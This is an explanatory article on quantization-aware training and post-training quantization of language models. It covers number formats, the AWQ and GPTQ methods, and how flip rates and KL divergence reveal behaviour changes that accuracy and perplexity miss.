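# Quantization-aware training and its effects on model behaviour beyond accuracy

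## What is quantization-aware training, and how does it differ from rounding a finished model?

Quantization-aware training (QAT) is a way of training a neural network so that it still works well when its numbers are stored in very few bits. A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers normally store each weight in 16 bits. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *AWQ* that the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3 fill 350 gigabytes at that precision, while one of NVIDIA's B200 graphics processors (GPUs) holds 192 gigabytes. Quantization shrinks a model by replacing every weight with the nearest value in a small set. Four bits can represent 16 values, and a 4-bit version of a model takes up about a quarter of the space of the 16-bit original.

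A quantized model also runs faster because its smaller weights take less time to fetch from memory. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token, fetching the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. With 4-bit weights and software built for them, Lin and colleagues generated text more than three times as fast as a common 16-bit implementation.

Developers can produce a quantized model in two main ways. In post-training quantization (PTQ), they take a finished 16-bit or 32-bit model (the original model) and round it with no further training or only a light adjustment. In quantization-aware training (QAT), they include the rounding during training, so the weights adjust to work well when rounded. Either way, developers mostly judge the result by its accuracy on benchmarks or by its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a sample of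 text (lower is better). Those scores can stay level while individual answers, confidence and refusals change.

### Integers and a shared scale

Suppose we want to put four weights, 0.91, −0.42, 0.13 and 0.05, on a grid of whole numbers from −7 to 7. We divide the largest, 0.91, by 7 to get the scale, 0.13, which is the distance between neighbouring grid points. We then divide each weight by the scale and round to the nearest whole number.

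| Weight | Divided by 0.13 | Stored integer | Value when used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 7 | 7 | 0.91 | 0 |
| −0.42 | −3.23 | −3 | −0.39 | +0.03 |
| 0.13 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

The computer stores the integers 7, −3, 1 and 0 and a single copy of the scale, 0.13. To use the weights, it multiplies each integer by the scale. Rounding moves no weight within the range by more than half a step, here 0.065, but the smallest weight becomes 0.

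The general rule, as Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, write it, has one more ingredient:

q = clamp(round(w / s) + z, lowest, highest)

ŵ = s × (q − z)

Here w is the weight, s the scale, q the stored integer and ŵ the value recovered from q. The clamp replaces any integer outside the grid with the nearest endpoint. The offset z shifts the grid for numbers that are not centred on zero; in the example it is 0. A signed 4-bit integer can run from −8 to 7, but the symmetric grid above leaves −8 unused. Lin and colleagues use a slightly different convention and divide the largest weight by 8, which would give the same four weights a scale of about 0.114 and somewhat different rounded values.

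The number of weights that share a scale matters a good deal, because one large weight coarsens the grid for every other weight in its block. If the first weight were 2.8 instead of 0.91, the scale would rise to 0.4, and both 0.13 and 0.05 would round to 0. Smaller blocks limit this effect to fewer weights but require storing more scales.

### What gets rounded

Weights are the easiest part of a model to quantize because they stay fixed once training ends. Developers may also quantize the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes from each input. Activations are harder to quantize because they change with every input. In the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, a few tokens also produce values so large that most of the others are rounded to a handful of grid points. Developers can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores a model's calculations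 for past tokens so that it doesn't have to repeat them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and errors in it may accumulate because every later token uses the same stored values. Song and colleagues found few methods that train a model for a rounded cache.

Labels of the form WnAm give the number of bits for weights (W) and for activations (A). W4A16 means 4-bit weights with activations left at 16 bits, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. *Qwen3.5*, a page in the documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, links to both a W4A16 and a W8A8 version of the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The label omits the block size, the kind of scale and the treatment of the cache, so two W4A16 versions of one model can contain different numbers.

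### Number formats

INT4, the simplest case, stores weights as 4-bit integers on an evenly spaced grid, often with one scale for every 128 weights. Q4_0 is a variety of INT4 used in llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models on their own computers. It groups weights into blocks of 32, each with its own 16-bit scale.

The newer formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 store each element as a 4-bit floating-point number (FP4), with one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. The possible magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with wider gaps between the larger values. Both formats multiply each block of elements by one shared scale, a pattern set out in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023). MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 elements and an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 elements and an 8-bit scale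 with a fractional part, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

Restricting scales to powers of two can make large weights less accurate. For a block whose largest weight is 0.91, the standard MXFP4 procedure gives a scale of 0.125. Since 0.91 / 0.125 is 7.28 and the grid ends at 6, the weight comes back as 0.75. NVFP4 (leaving its matrix-wide scale aside) can use a scale of 0.156, which brings the weight back as 0.94. The weight of 0.05, which the integer grid rounded to zero, becomes 0.06 in MXFP4 and 0.08 in NVFP4, because FP4 has a point at one half. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) treats the power-of-two scale as the decisive weakness of MXFP4 and estimates that NVFP4 cuts the mismatch at the top of the grid from a factor of up to 1.5 to a few percent.

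| Format | Stored values | Weights per scale | Scale | Bits per weight, with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | integers | often 128 | 16-bit | about 4.13 |
| Q4_0 | integers | 32 | 16-bit | 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | FP4 | 32 | 8-bit, powers of two only | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | FP4 | 16 | 8-bit with a fraction, plus one per matrix | 4.5 |
| Ternary | −1, 0, 1 | 128 up to a whole matrix | usually 16-bit | about 1.63 to 1.75 |

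The term "4-bit" alone therefore specifies little about a number format. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, notes that an MXFP4 matrix and an NVFP4 matrix can have identical stored elements but represent different weights.

Ternary models round even more coarsely, restricting each weight to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. Three equally likely values carry about 1.58 bits of information, which gives the best-known example, BitNet b1.58, its name. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets the scale to the average absolute weight of a whole matrix. For the four weights in the example, that average is 0.38, and they would become 0.38, −0.38, 0 and 0. Rounding this coarsely would wreck most finished models. Ma and colleagues instead trained theirs from scratch with ternary rounding and 8-bit activations. With 700 million weights, BitNet b1.58 predicted text worse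 than a comparable 16-bit model (perplexity 12.87 against 12.33). With 3 billion, it did slightly better than the 16-bit model (9.91 against 10.04) and used less than a third of the memory.

A ternary model can also be made without such training, so a file's ternary format doesn't show how the model was made. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) examined 29 ternary models, including fourteen trained in ternary form from the start, five from a study of QAT, and five PTQ versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion weights.

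### Rounding a finished model

PTQ typically has three steps. First, the developer chooses a format and decides which layers to leave in high precision. Next, the developer runs the original model on some sample texts, called the calibration data, to see what sizes of numbers occur inside it. The software then uses those observations to set the scales, and rounds and saves the weights. The simplest rule for setting scales maps the largest value seen during calibration to the top of the grid. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* that this rule works surprisingly well in many cases. If only the weights need rounding, a developer can skip the sample texts and round each weight to the nearest grid point. This usually does little harm at 8 bits but is often harmful at 3 or 4 bits, so better methods use the calibration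 data to decide which errors matter.

AWQ, a method by Lin and colleagues, starts from the finding that a small fraction of weights matters far more than the rest, and that these weights multiply large activations. Rounding the weights of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, to the nearest 3-bit value raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. When the team kept 16-bit precision for the 1% of weight channels (groups of weights that multiply the same input) with the largest activations, perplexity fell to 11.39. Choosing the 1% by the size of the weights hardly helped.

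Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is slow on hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them instead. It multiplies their weights by some factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged apart from rounding. For example, a factor of 2 turns a weight of 0.05 into 0.10, which rounds to the grid point 0.13. Because the input is halved, the weight then acts like 0.065, which is much closer to 0.05 than the 0 it would have rounded to without scaling. This works as long as the enlarged weight does not become the largest in its block and increase the rounding step for its neighbours. Raising the factor from 2 to 4 made perplexity slightly worse. AWQ searches for the factors that change each layer's output least on the calibration data. On OPT-6.7B, with every weight at 3 bits, it matched the mixed version's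 perplexity of 11.39.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights one layer at a time. Let W be the layer's weights, Ŵ the rounded weights and X the layer's inputs when the calibration data runs through the model. The method looks for the Ŵ that minimises ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared change in the layer's output. It rounds the weights column by column, and after each column it adjusts the remaining unrounded weights to offset the error. The size of each adjustment depends on which inputs rise and fall together, which GPTQ calculates from the matrix 2XXᵀ. Suppose the weights −0.42 and 0.05 always received equal inputs. Only their sum would affect the output, so if GPTQ rounded −0.42 up by 0.03, it could subtract 0.03 from the other weight before rounding it.

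Frantar and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize a 175-billion-weight model to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU-hours, with little loss in perplexity. *G²PTQ* (2026) still describes GPTQ and its variants as the de facto standard for PTQ. It also criticizes them for assuming that a finished model is fully trained and therefore ignoring the gradient, which training uses to determine which way to adjust each weight.

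Both methods depend on the calibration data, GPTQ more than AWQ. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its corrections too closely to the calibration samples and distort the model's behaviour on other kinds of text, whereas AWQ uses only average activation sizes from the samples. They were presenting AWQ as a rival method, but the mechanism is straightforward. A correction that relies on two inputs being correlated fails on texts where they aren't. A developer who calibrates on English encyclopedia articles therefore favours users whose texts resemble those articles.

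"Calibration" also has an unrelated meaning in statistics and machine learning, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Running calibration data through a model doesn't make it calibrated in this sense. Below, "calibration" alone refers to confidence, and "calibration data" refers to the sample texts.

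### Training under simulated rounding

During training, QAT updates a high-precision master copy of every weight. At each step, the software computes a rounded version from the master copy and uses it in the forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into a prediction. An ordinary layer computes f(Wx + b), where W is the weights, x is the input and b is a constant offset. A layer under QAT computes f(Ŵx + b), where Ŵ is the rounded weights. It also rounds x if the finished model is to have quantized activations.

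Quantization-aware training simulates rounding while the model trains. PyTorch's *Quantization-Aware Training (QAT)* (2026), the manual for a widely used set of training tools, describes this as "fake quantization". The software rounds each number to the grid and scales it back, but the result stays in floating point and saves no memory yet. In PyTorch, a "prepare" step inserts the fake rounding into the model, training proceeds as usual, and a "convert" step then replaces the simulation with real low-bit storage.

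After the forward pass, the software computes the loss, which measures how far off the prediction was. A language model's ordinary task loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Because of rounding, a model trained on the true gradient would not learn anything. If a weight moves from 0.05 to 0.051, its rounded value is still 0, so the loss does not change and the true gradient is zero. At 0.065 the rounded value jumps from 0 to 0.13, and the gradient is undefined at that point.

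The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which leaves the rounding in the forward pass and ignores it in the backward pass. In the words of *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021), it "approximates the gradient of the rounding operator as 1". With L for the loss:

∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂ŵ if w lies within the range of the grid, and 0 if it lies outside

So the software measures the slope of the loss at the rounded weight and applies it to the master copy.

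With the scale fixed at 0.13, the weight 0.05 from the earlier example rounds to 0. If the gradient at 0 favours a larger weight and each step adds 0.01 to the master copy, the master copy is 0.06 after one step, and the forward pass still uses 0. After two steps it is 0.07, and 0.07 / 0.13 is 0.54, which rounds to 1, so the forward pass uses 0.13. Without a master copy, the weight would stay at 0, because every step would start from 0, reach 0.01 and round back to 0. The new value is further from the original 0.05 than 0 was. PTQ is designed to stay close to the original model, weight by weight or layer by layer, while QAT with the task loss takes whatever grid values lower the loss.

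In practice the scale moves too. Some methods recompute it from the current weights; others learn it by gradient along with everything else.

The straight-through estimator is a useful approximation, but it can cause problems in training. *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (2022) examines weights that never settle. Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.08, but the nearest values on the grid are 0 and 0.13. When the weight rounds to 0, the gradient pushes the master copy up past the midpoint of 0.065, and when it rounds to 0.13, the gradient pushes the master copy back down, so the rounded value keeps flipping between the two. Where such a weight ends up depends partly on when training stops. *StableQAT* (2026) attributes noisy and biased updates to the mismatch between the estimator and real rounding, and finds that the problem is worst at very low bit widths, where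 the grid steps are largest.

In their survey, Song and colleagues rate QAT as largely mature at 8 bits and practical at 4 bits, with sharp losses below 3 bits. PyTorch publishes 4-bit results for several small models, expressed as the percentage of the loss from plain rounding that QAT recovered. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, for instance, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 80.8% at 16 bits, 76.2% after rounding to INT4 and 78.3% with QAT, a recovery of 45%. Across all the models and tests in the PyTorch tables, QAT with short fine-tuning runs recovered between 18% and 67% of the loss.

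The drawback of QAT is that it requires a training run. The master copy and the optimizer's records must be held in memory, so making the small model takes more hardware than running the large one. QAT also ideally uses the loss and data from the original training, which is difficult when a modern model has gone through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), or when its developer has not released the data.

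### Distillation and training in low precision

Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) keeps the simulated rounding and the master copy and replaces the loss. Xin and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, run the original model alongside the quantized one and train the quantized model to give each possible next token the same probability. Their loss is the KL divergence,

Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the original model's probability for token y, q(y) is the quantized model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Their runs took between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens of text, far less than the original training. Whether a developer picks this loss or the task loss has a large effect on how closely the result resembles the original model.

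Unlike QAT, training entirely in low precision is meant to make training itself faster. QAT rounds only in the forward pass and leaves the gradients in high precision, whereas low-precision training also rounds in the backward pass, so that both passes can run on fast low-bit hardware. For a long time, developers used such methods only for speed and still ran the finished model at 16 bits.

In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab described in *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* how it had combined the two purposes in training its model Inkling 2 Small. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Those expert layers ran in NVFP4 in every forward pass, from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. The backward pass ran in MXFP8, an 8-bit relative of MXFP4, because gradients are sensitive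 to bias: rounding errors that always lean the same way add up over the many tokens of a batch, while random ones largely cancel out. The company therefore used stochastic rounding, which picks the upper or lower grid point at random, with odds set so that the average result equals the original value. On a grid with points at 0 and 0.13, a value of 0.05 would go up 38% of the time.

In its largest jobs, training with the recipe was 8% faster in pretraining and 20% faster in reinforcement learning than training in MXFP8 throughout. The final 4-bit model also needed no pass over calibration data, because it had used 4-bit experts throughout training. However, this means there is no separately trained 16-bit original, which is what researchers would usually compare the model with to see how quantization changed its behaviour.

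By late 2026, low-bit training had spread well beyond research prototypes. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). A smaller model for laptops, Inkling 2 Mini, followed on 20 November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that it takes up about 20 gigabytes, with most weights trained and deployed in NVFP4 and the last four layers in MXFP8. Google has published QAT versions of its open Gemma models. Low-bit training is also spreading to reinforcement learning. In LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026), runs of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model in five MXFP8 and NVFP4 configurations earned rewards that closely tracked those of a 16-bit run.

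## How can a model's behaviour change while its accuracy stays the same?

Accuracy depends only on how many answers are correct, so changes in individual answers can cancel out. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If quantization makes 60 of its right answers wrong and 60 of its wrong answers right, its accuracy is still 70%.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
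| Right before | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 70% before and after, but 120 of the 1,000 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each of these changes is a flip, so the flip rate is 12%. In principle, it could be as high as 60% with no change in accuracy, if the model correctly answered all 300 questions it used to miss and missed 300 it used to answer correctly.

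### Flips in practice

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. They applied six PTQ schemes, three at 8 bits and three at 4 bits, to five chat models (Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes and 01.AI's Yi in two). In their summary of results across seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about 2%, while flips reached 13.6%. Only one scheme, GPTQ with 8-bit weights, caused almost no flips.

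Harder tasks had more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, but only 3 to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, 12 to 30% of answers flipped, even though some of those models had 8-bit weights. Larger models had fewer flips, though Llama 2 70B still changed 3 to 8% of its results at 4 bits.

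These figures leave out cases where a model changes one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the MMLU figures by 43%. Some later papers include these cases in the flip rate, so flip rates from different papers aren't always comparable.

The pattern holds in newer models. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, rounded Llama-3.1-8B to Q4_0. Its PIQA accuracy fell from 77.3% to 77.2%, but 4.08% of its answers flipped, or about 75 of 1,838, for a net loss of about two correct answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Clef, a 27-billion-weight model from Cloudflare that picks one option from a fixed list. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version got six fewer right than the original, with 436 answers changing from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

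Some of these changes aren't caused by rounding. On a smaller set of 2,400 questions, Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the server, switched software, changed how many requests ran together, and swapped the routine that does the arithmetic. Each of these changed between 0 and 0.92% of the answers. Quantization to 8 bits changed 0.9 to 2.1%, and quantization to 4 bits changed 3.5 to 5.8% (both ranges include changes from one wrong answer to another). Rounding clearly causes most of the changes at 4 bits, but a flip rate of 1% at 8 bits may be mostly due to ordinary variation between runs and setups.

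### Margins and the flip condition

Quantization slightly shifts the score of every possible answer. Whether this changes the model's choice depends on the margin, which is the top answer's lead over the second. If the margin is g, the top answer stays on top as long as every score moves by less than g/2.

Before quantization, the top answer leads every rival by at least g. If the top answer loses less than g/2 and a rival gains less than g/2, the lead shrinks by less than g, so the top answer stays ahead. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives this condition for probabilities, and *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) derives it for the raw scores from which a model computes them.

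Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The margin between A and B is 0.3, so A remains the model's answer as long as every probability shifts by less than 0.15. With shifts of 0.1, the worst case is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and A is still the answer. Larger shifts can change the answer but don't always do so. With shifts of 0.2, A can fall to 0.4 while B rises to 0.5, which makes B the answer. But A can also rise to 0.8 while B falls to 0.1, which changes only the model's confidence.

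For a whole benchmark, the number of changed answers depends both on how far the scores move and on how many questions were close to begin with. The paper on inversion attacks turns this into a bound. For any threshold t,

share of changed answers ≤ share of questions with a margin of at most 2t + (average shift) / t

where the shift for each question is the largest movement in any of its probabilities. If 5% of questions have margins of 0.2 or less and the average shift is 0.005, then setting t to 0.1 gives a bound of 5% + 5%, or 10%. Real models do much better than such worst cases. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, calculated a closely related bound for many compressed models, and they typically reached only 16% of it.

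Margins can also shrink without any answer changing. *HiFA4* (2026) compares a 16-bit model with versions that use a 4-bit format for attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. On questions that every version answered correctly, plain 4-bit rounding noticeably shrank the margins. This moved the model closer to a flip on those questions, a change that accuracy doesn't measure.

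### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

One might at first expect a good model to lose far more right answers than it gains, because it starts with more right answers than wrong ones. On a question with four options, a right answer can also change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can be corrected only by changing to the one right option.

Margins explain much of why changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right balance out. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore more likely to change. Under one 4-bit scheme, 13.2% of them changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Across most of the models and schemes, wrong answers changed at least about twice as often as right ones. When a wrong answer changes, it has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming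 right by luck, and in practice the chance is somewhat higher because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

How fully the gains and losses cancel out depends on the model's accuracy. At the rates for Llama 2 70B, a model that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right would lose 25 right answers and change 66 wrong ones. A third of those 66, or 22, would become right, for a net loss of only three questions. A model that starts with 700 right answers would lose 35 and change about 40 wrong ones. Even if half of those 40 became right, it would gain only 20, and its accuracy would fall by 1.5 percentage points. The cancellation is therefore often incomplete, so we should expect small drops in accuracy like those Dutta and colleagues observed.

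Another, more general reason, which applies to right and wrong answers alike, is that most changes happen at near ties, where the original model gave its top options almost equal probability. Suppose it gives two options probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, and these match how often each is right. Switching from the first to the second then lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.01, so a hundred such switches would lose about one correct answer on average.

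### What perplexity misses

Perplexity has a similar blind spot. It depends on the average log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −average of log p )

Suppose the original model gives two successive tokens a probability of 0.5 each, so its perplexity on them is 2. A quantized version gives the first token 0.8 and the second 0.3125. The first probability has risen by a factor of 1.6 and the second has fallen by the same factor, so the changes in log-probability cancel and the perplexity is still 2.

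Any noise in the log-probabilities that averages to zero has this effect, however large the noise. Dutta and colleagues plotted the changes token by token on Wikipedia text for four quantization schemes, and the quantized values looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added. They offer this as an analogy and don't claim that rounding behaves like random noise. In the published abstract of *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, they call accuracy and perplexity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating compressed models.

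### KL divergence

KL divergence, the loss used in quantization-aware distillation, instead compares the two models' probabilities directly. The following example compares an original model with two quantized versions of it when there are two possible outcomes.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL divergence from the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | A |
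| Version 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.105 | A |
| Version 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.081 | B |

For version 2, the KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.6) = 0.243 − 0.162 = 0.081, using natural logarithms. Unlike in perplexity, opposite changes don't cancel, because any difference between the two distributions makes the total positive. But KL divergence is a poor guide to whether the answer to a single question changes, since version 2 changes its answer despite having a smaller divergence than version 1, which keeps its answer.

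Over many questions, KL divergence and flips tend to rise together. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between them on MMLU. Almeida Felicio studied 802 altered copies of 19 open models and found that, on a given body of text, the share of positions where the model's top token changes grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. This is because a small shift of size ε in the scores changes the margins in proportion to ε, but the KL divergence in proportion to ε². Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only about halves the number of changed tokens.

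This also explains why perplexity changes so little. On text sampled from the original model, the expected increase in log-perplexity equals the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.01 raises perplexity by about 1%. At the conversion rates Almeida Felicio measured, the same divergence changes the top token at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions, depending on the model and text.

Almost all of this evidence concerns models that developers rounded after training, but Almeida Felicio also tested one QAT family, Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights. Compared with plain rounding of the original models to the same Q4_0 format, the QAT versions had 29 to 57% as much KL divergence and 55 to 77% as many changed tokens, so the number of changed tokens fell roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Reporting only the reduction in KL divergence therefore makes QAT look better at preserving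 the original model's choices than it is.

KL divergence is also hard to compare between reports that use different test texts, because a few tokens with very large changes can dominate the average. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, avoids much of this problem. It is 0.2 for both versions in the table. Almeida Felicio took pairs from different reports of compressed models whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. The model with the lower KL divergence had changed more tokens in 11% of the pairs, compared with 1% for the model with the lower total variation.

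A flip count can also mislead, because a model can change without any of its answers flipping. Qamar and colleagues tested two small models that answered "true" to every question in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Both scored 62.2% at every precision from 16 bits down to 2, with no flips, although the probabilities behind those answers changed.

### Correctness agreement from 8 bits to 2

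Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose another measure, correctness agreement: the share of questions that both the original and the quantized model answer correctly. In the worked case at the start it is 64%. Together with the two accuracies, it gives the flip rate:

flips = original accuracy + quantized accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

For the worked case, that is 70% + 70% − 128% = 12%.

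The team rounded four open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each, to eight llama.cpp formats, from 8 bits down to 2, and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows correctness agreement on ARC, a set of school science questions, followed in brackets by the flip rates calculated from the formula.

| Model | Original accuracy | 8 bits (Q8_0) | 4 bits (Q4_K) | 2 bits (Q2_K) |
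|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1% | 57.3% (22.3%) | 57.3% (21.5%) | 50.2% (27.9%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 59.4% | 51.0% (27.3%) | 50.2% (28.3%) | 47.5% (28.7%) |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8% | 67.8% (16.2%) | 68.0% (16.0%) | 65.3% (18.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 62.0% (21.3%) | 61.9% (21.8%) | 59.3% (25.3%) |

The highest agreement on any benchmark was 68.2%, for a 6-bit version of Mistral-7B on ARC. Rababah and colleagues take this to mean that 31.8% of answers flipped, but that figure includes questions that both models got wrong, and the formula gives a flip rate of 15.4%.

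Even the corrected rates look too high to be the effect of rounding alone. They run from 16 to 27%, whereas for the same 8-bit format, Q8_0, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that about 1% of answers changed, and Qamar and colleagues found a flip rate of 1.05% for one model on MMLU. Mistral-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rises from 5.54 in the original to 6.98 at 8 bits, then barely changes between 8 bits and 4. Vicuna-7B's accuracy on ARC even rises by more than ten points at 8 bits. Most likely, the team ran the original models in a different set-up from the quantized ones, for example with different software or prompts. If so, the comparison among the quantized versions is more trustworthy than the comparison with the originals. Among the quantized versions, agreement holds steady from 8 bits to 4, slips a little in some models at 3, and falls clearly at 2.

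Another of their examples is weak because both versions of the model were close to guessing. Vicuna-7B scored 52% on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, both originally and at 6 bits, and each question has only two options. The two versions were both right on only 29.4% of the questions, but two models guessing independently with 52% accuracy would both be right on 27%.

To explain the changes, Rababah and colleagues examined the weights in the models' attention layers. Query and key weights determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and value and output weights determine what it takes from them. The overall distribution of the weights stayed close to the original from 8 bits down to 5, but became distorted at 3 and 2 bits, most of all for the query and key weights. That would fit a model that starts attending to the wrong words, but the evidence is only correlational, because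 the team did not test whether keeping the query and key weights in high precision would restore the answers. The divergence between the original and rounded query and key weights also fits this explanation badly, since it peaks at 3 bits and is much lower at 2, where the models' behaviour is worst.

### When flips matter

Changes in which questions a model gets right can matter even when its score stays the same. Dutta and colleagues support this with results from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 graded free-form answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.23 in its six quantized versions. For the larger models, more flips on MMLU were associated with a bigger drop on MT-Bench. The team also read the answers and found that the 4-bit model often failed to follow instructions. For instance, when asked to include only books published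 after 1980, it listed some from 1954.

This evidence is modest because the test is small and the authors picked the examples by hand. They also attribute the higher scores of some quantized versions of the smaller models, compared with the originals, to noise in GPT-4's grading. They describe flips as only a warning that performance may be worse.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, make a stronger case for the objection. They separate the number of flips from their direction:

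change in score = (flips / questions) × (2f − 1)

where f is the share of flips that are improvements. In the worked case f is one half, so the change is zero. The team compared 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model from Mistral. Among the versions closest to the originals, KL divergence tracked the number of flips (rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.55), but it showed no reliable relationship with the benchmark score (0.00 and −0.24). It was a good guide to quality only among heavily damaged versions. The close groups had just 17 and 16 members, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, and all four authors give ByteShape, which publishes quantized models of its own, as an affiliation. But the central point follows from the formula: a flip count on its own can't show whether a model got better or worse. Almeida Felicio gives a striking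 case with pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. Two pruned versions of a Gemma model changed nearly the same share of tokens, yet one lost 33 points of accuracy on mathematics problems and the other gained 5.

The objection is therefore right when only the total number of errors matters and the benchmark closely resembles the job. For example, a company choosing a model to sort a large archive of documents can go by accuracy if it has no earlier model to match and every error is equally serious. It has no reason to prefer the original model's mistakes to the same number of different ones.

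Equal accuracy is not enough when the quantized model has to stand in for the original. Software tests that compare new outputs with stored ones fail whenever an output changes, even if the new output is better. In speculative decoding, a technique for faster text generation, a small model proposes tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them, so each rejection slows generation. Where a model helps decide individual cases, such as medical referrals, the 60 patients whose right answers became wrong gain nothing from the 60 whose answers improved, and the new errors may affect some groups more than others. Safety tests of the original model apply to a released 4-bit version only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

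## Does quantization-aware training restore the original model or make a new one?

The answer depends mostly on the training loss. Ordinary QAT trains the quantized model to predict the next token of some dataset, so the model adapts to both the rounding and the dataset. It can therefore score as well as the original but behave differently. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) instead trains the quantized model to reproduce the original model's probabilities on the training text, which is meant to preserve the original's behaviour.

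### Two targets for one token

Suppose a text begins "For breakfast she had", and the only plausible next tokens are "toast", "eggs" and "porridge". Rounding has shifted the model's probabilities slightly, and the training text continues with "eggs". Each training step changes a token's raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the quantized model's current probability. QAT sets the target to 1 for "eggs" and 0 for every other token, while QAD uses the original model's probability for each token.

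| | toast | eggs | porridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Quantized model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Direction and size of the QAT step | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Direction and size of the QAD step | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Rounding had already made "eggs" too likely compared with the original. QAD corrects this, and QAT makes it worse.

Over many sentences the difference can average out. If 60% of similar sentences continue with "toast", 30% with "eggs" and 10% with "porridge", the average QAT step is +0.1, −0.1 and 0, the same as the QAD step. In general, with d for the frequencies of next tokens in the training text and q for the quantized model's probabilities,

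average cross-entropy = H(d) + KL(d ‖ q)

Cross-entropy, the ordinary task loss of a language model, equals the entropy of the text, H(d), plus the model's divergence from the dataset. H(d) doesn't depend on the model, so quantization-aware training (QAT) minimises the quantized model's divergence from the dataset. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) instead minimises its divergence from the original model. The two goals coincide only if the dataset's text has the same distribution as the original model's output.

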